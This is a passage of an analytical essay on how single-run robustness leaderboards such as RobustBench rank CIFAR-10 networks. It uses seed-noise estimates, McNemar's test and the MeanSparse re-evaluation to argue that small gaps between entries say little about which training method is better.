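A group that can train each method only once can still use McNemar's test to support a claim about the two networks. It can also state how large a difference between single runs must be to be distinguishable from seed noise. If earlier work found a standard deviation of 0.3 points, that difference is $1.96\sqrt2\times0.3$, or about 0.8 points.

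### What leaderboards rank

RobustBench lists one result per network, with no column for seeds or deviations. To enter, a network must have useful gradients, give a fixed output for a fixed input, and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Croce and colleagues also require a public paper and the network's weights, though the weights need not be public. They flag a result as possibly unreliable if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks have finished.

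The ranking uses the highest robust error that any accepted evaluation has found for each entry. As of April 2026, the top ten CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 had errors from 26.29% to 32.69%, and the gaps between neighbours ranged from 0.33 to 1.51 points, with a median of 0.61. If each network had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.25 points, two equally good methods would differ by more than 0.69 points in one comparison out of twenty. Five of the nine gaps are smaller than that. The standard deviation may well be different for these networks, though, because most are much larger than the ones in the repeated experiments and were trained on millions of synthetic images.

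The second entry is the top-ranked network with an operation called MeanSparse added after training. Under AutoAttack alone, it has a lower error than the original, 24.72% against 26.29%. A further attack, which uses an approximate gradient for the added operation, raised its error to 26.90% and put it behind the original. Ranking by the strongest known attack is sensible for someone choosing a network, but it also makes a network's position depend on how hard people have tried to break it.

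Even without noise, most of the gaps would be weak evidence about training methods. The entries in fifth and tenth place come from the same paper, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, but the larger network, trained with 50 million synthetic images, is 3.4 points better than the smaller one, trained with 20 million. That difference is more than twice the largest gap between neighbouring entries. The ninth and tenth entries come closest to a comparison of methods, because they come from two papers that used the same architecture and the same number of synthetic images. Their errors differ by 0.42 points, or 42 images. This difference would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 4.6% of test images, and even then the test would establish only that one network is better than the other.

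There is still a good case for single-run leaderboards. Someone who downloads a network gets those exact weights, so results from other seeds don't matter to them. Independent evaluation with a common attack corrects many errors in published figures, and requiring several seeds would exclude groups that can afford only one large run. Mattson and colleagues instead compared how quickly hardware and software systems can train a network to a set quality. Because this comparison is about the training process, they wrote timing rules to reduce the effect of randomness.

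Croce and colleagues also want their leaderboard "to clearly identify the most successful ideas in training robust models", but one network per entry is not enough to do that when the gaps between entries are small. Publishing each network's result on every test image would at least allow paired tests, and the leaderboard could then mark neighbouring entries that these tests cannot distinguish. Bouthillier and colleagues similarly recommend that tables of methods highlight every method within the significance bounds of the best one. To learn which training idea works better, groups would still have to submit several networks per method, trained from different seeds under matched settings.
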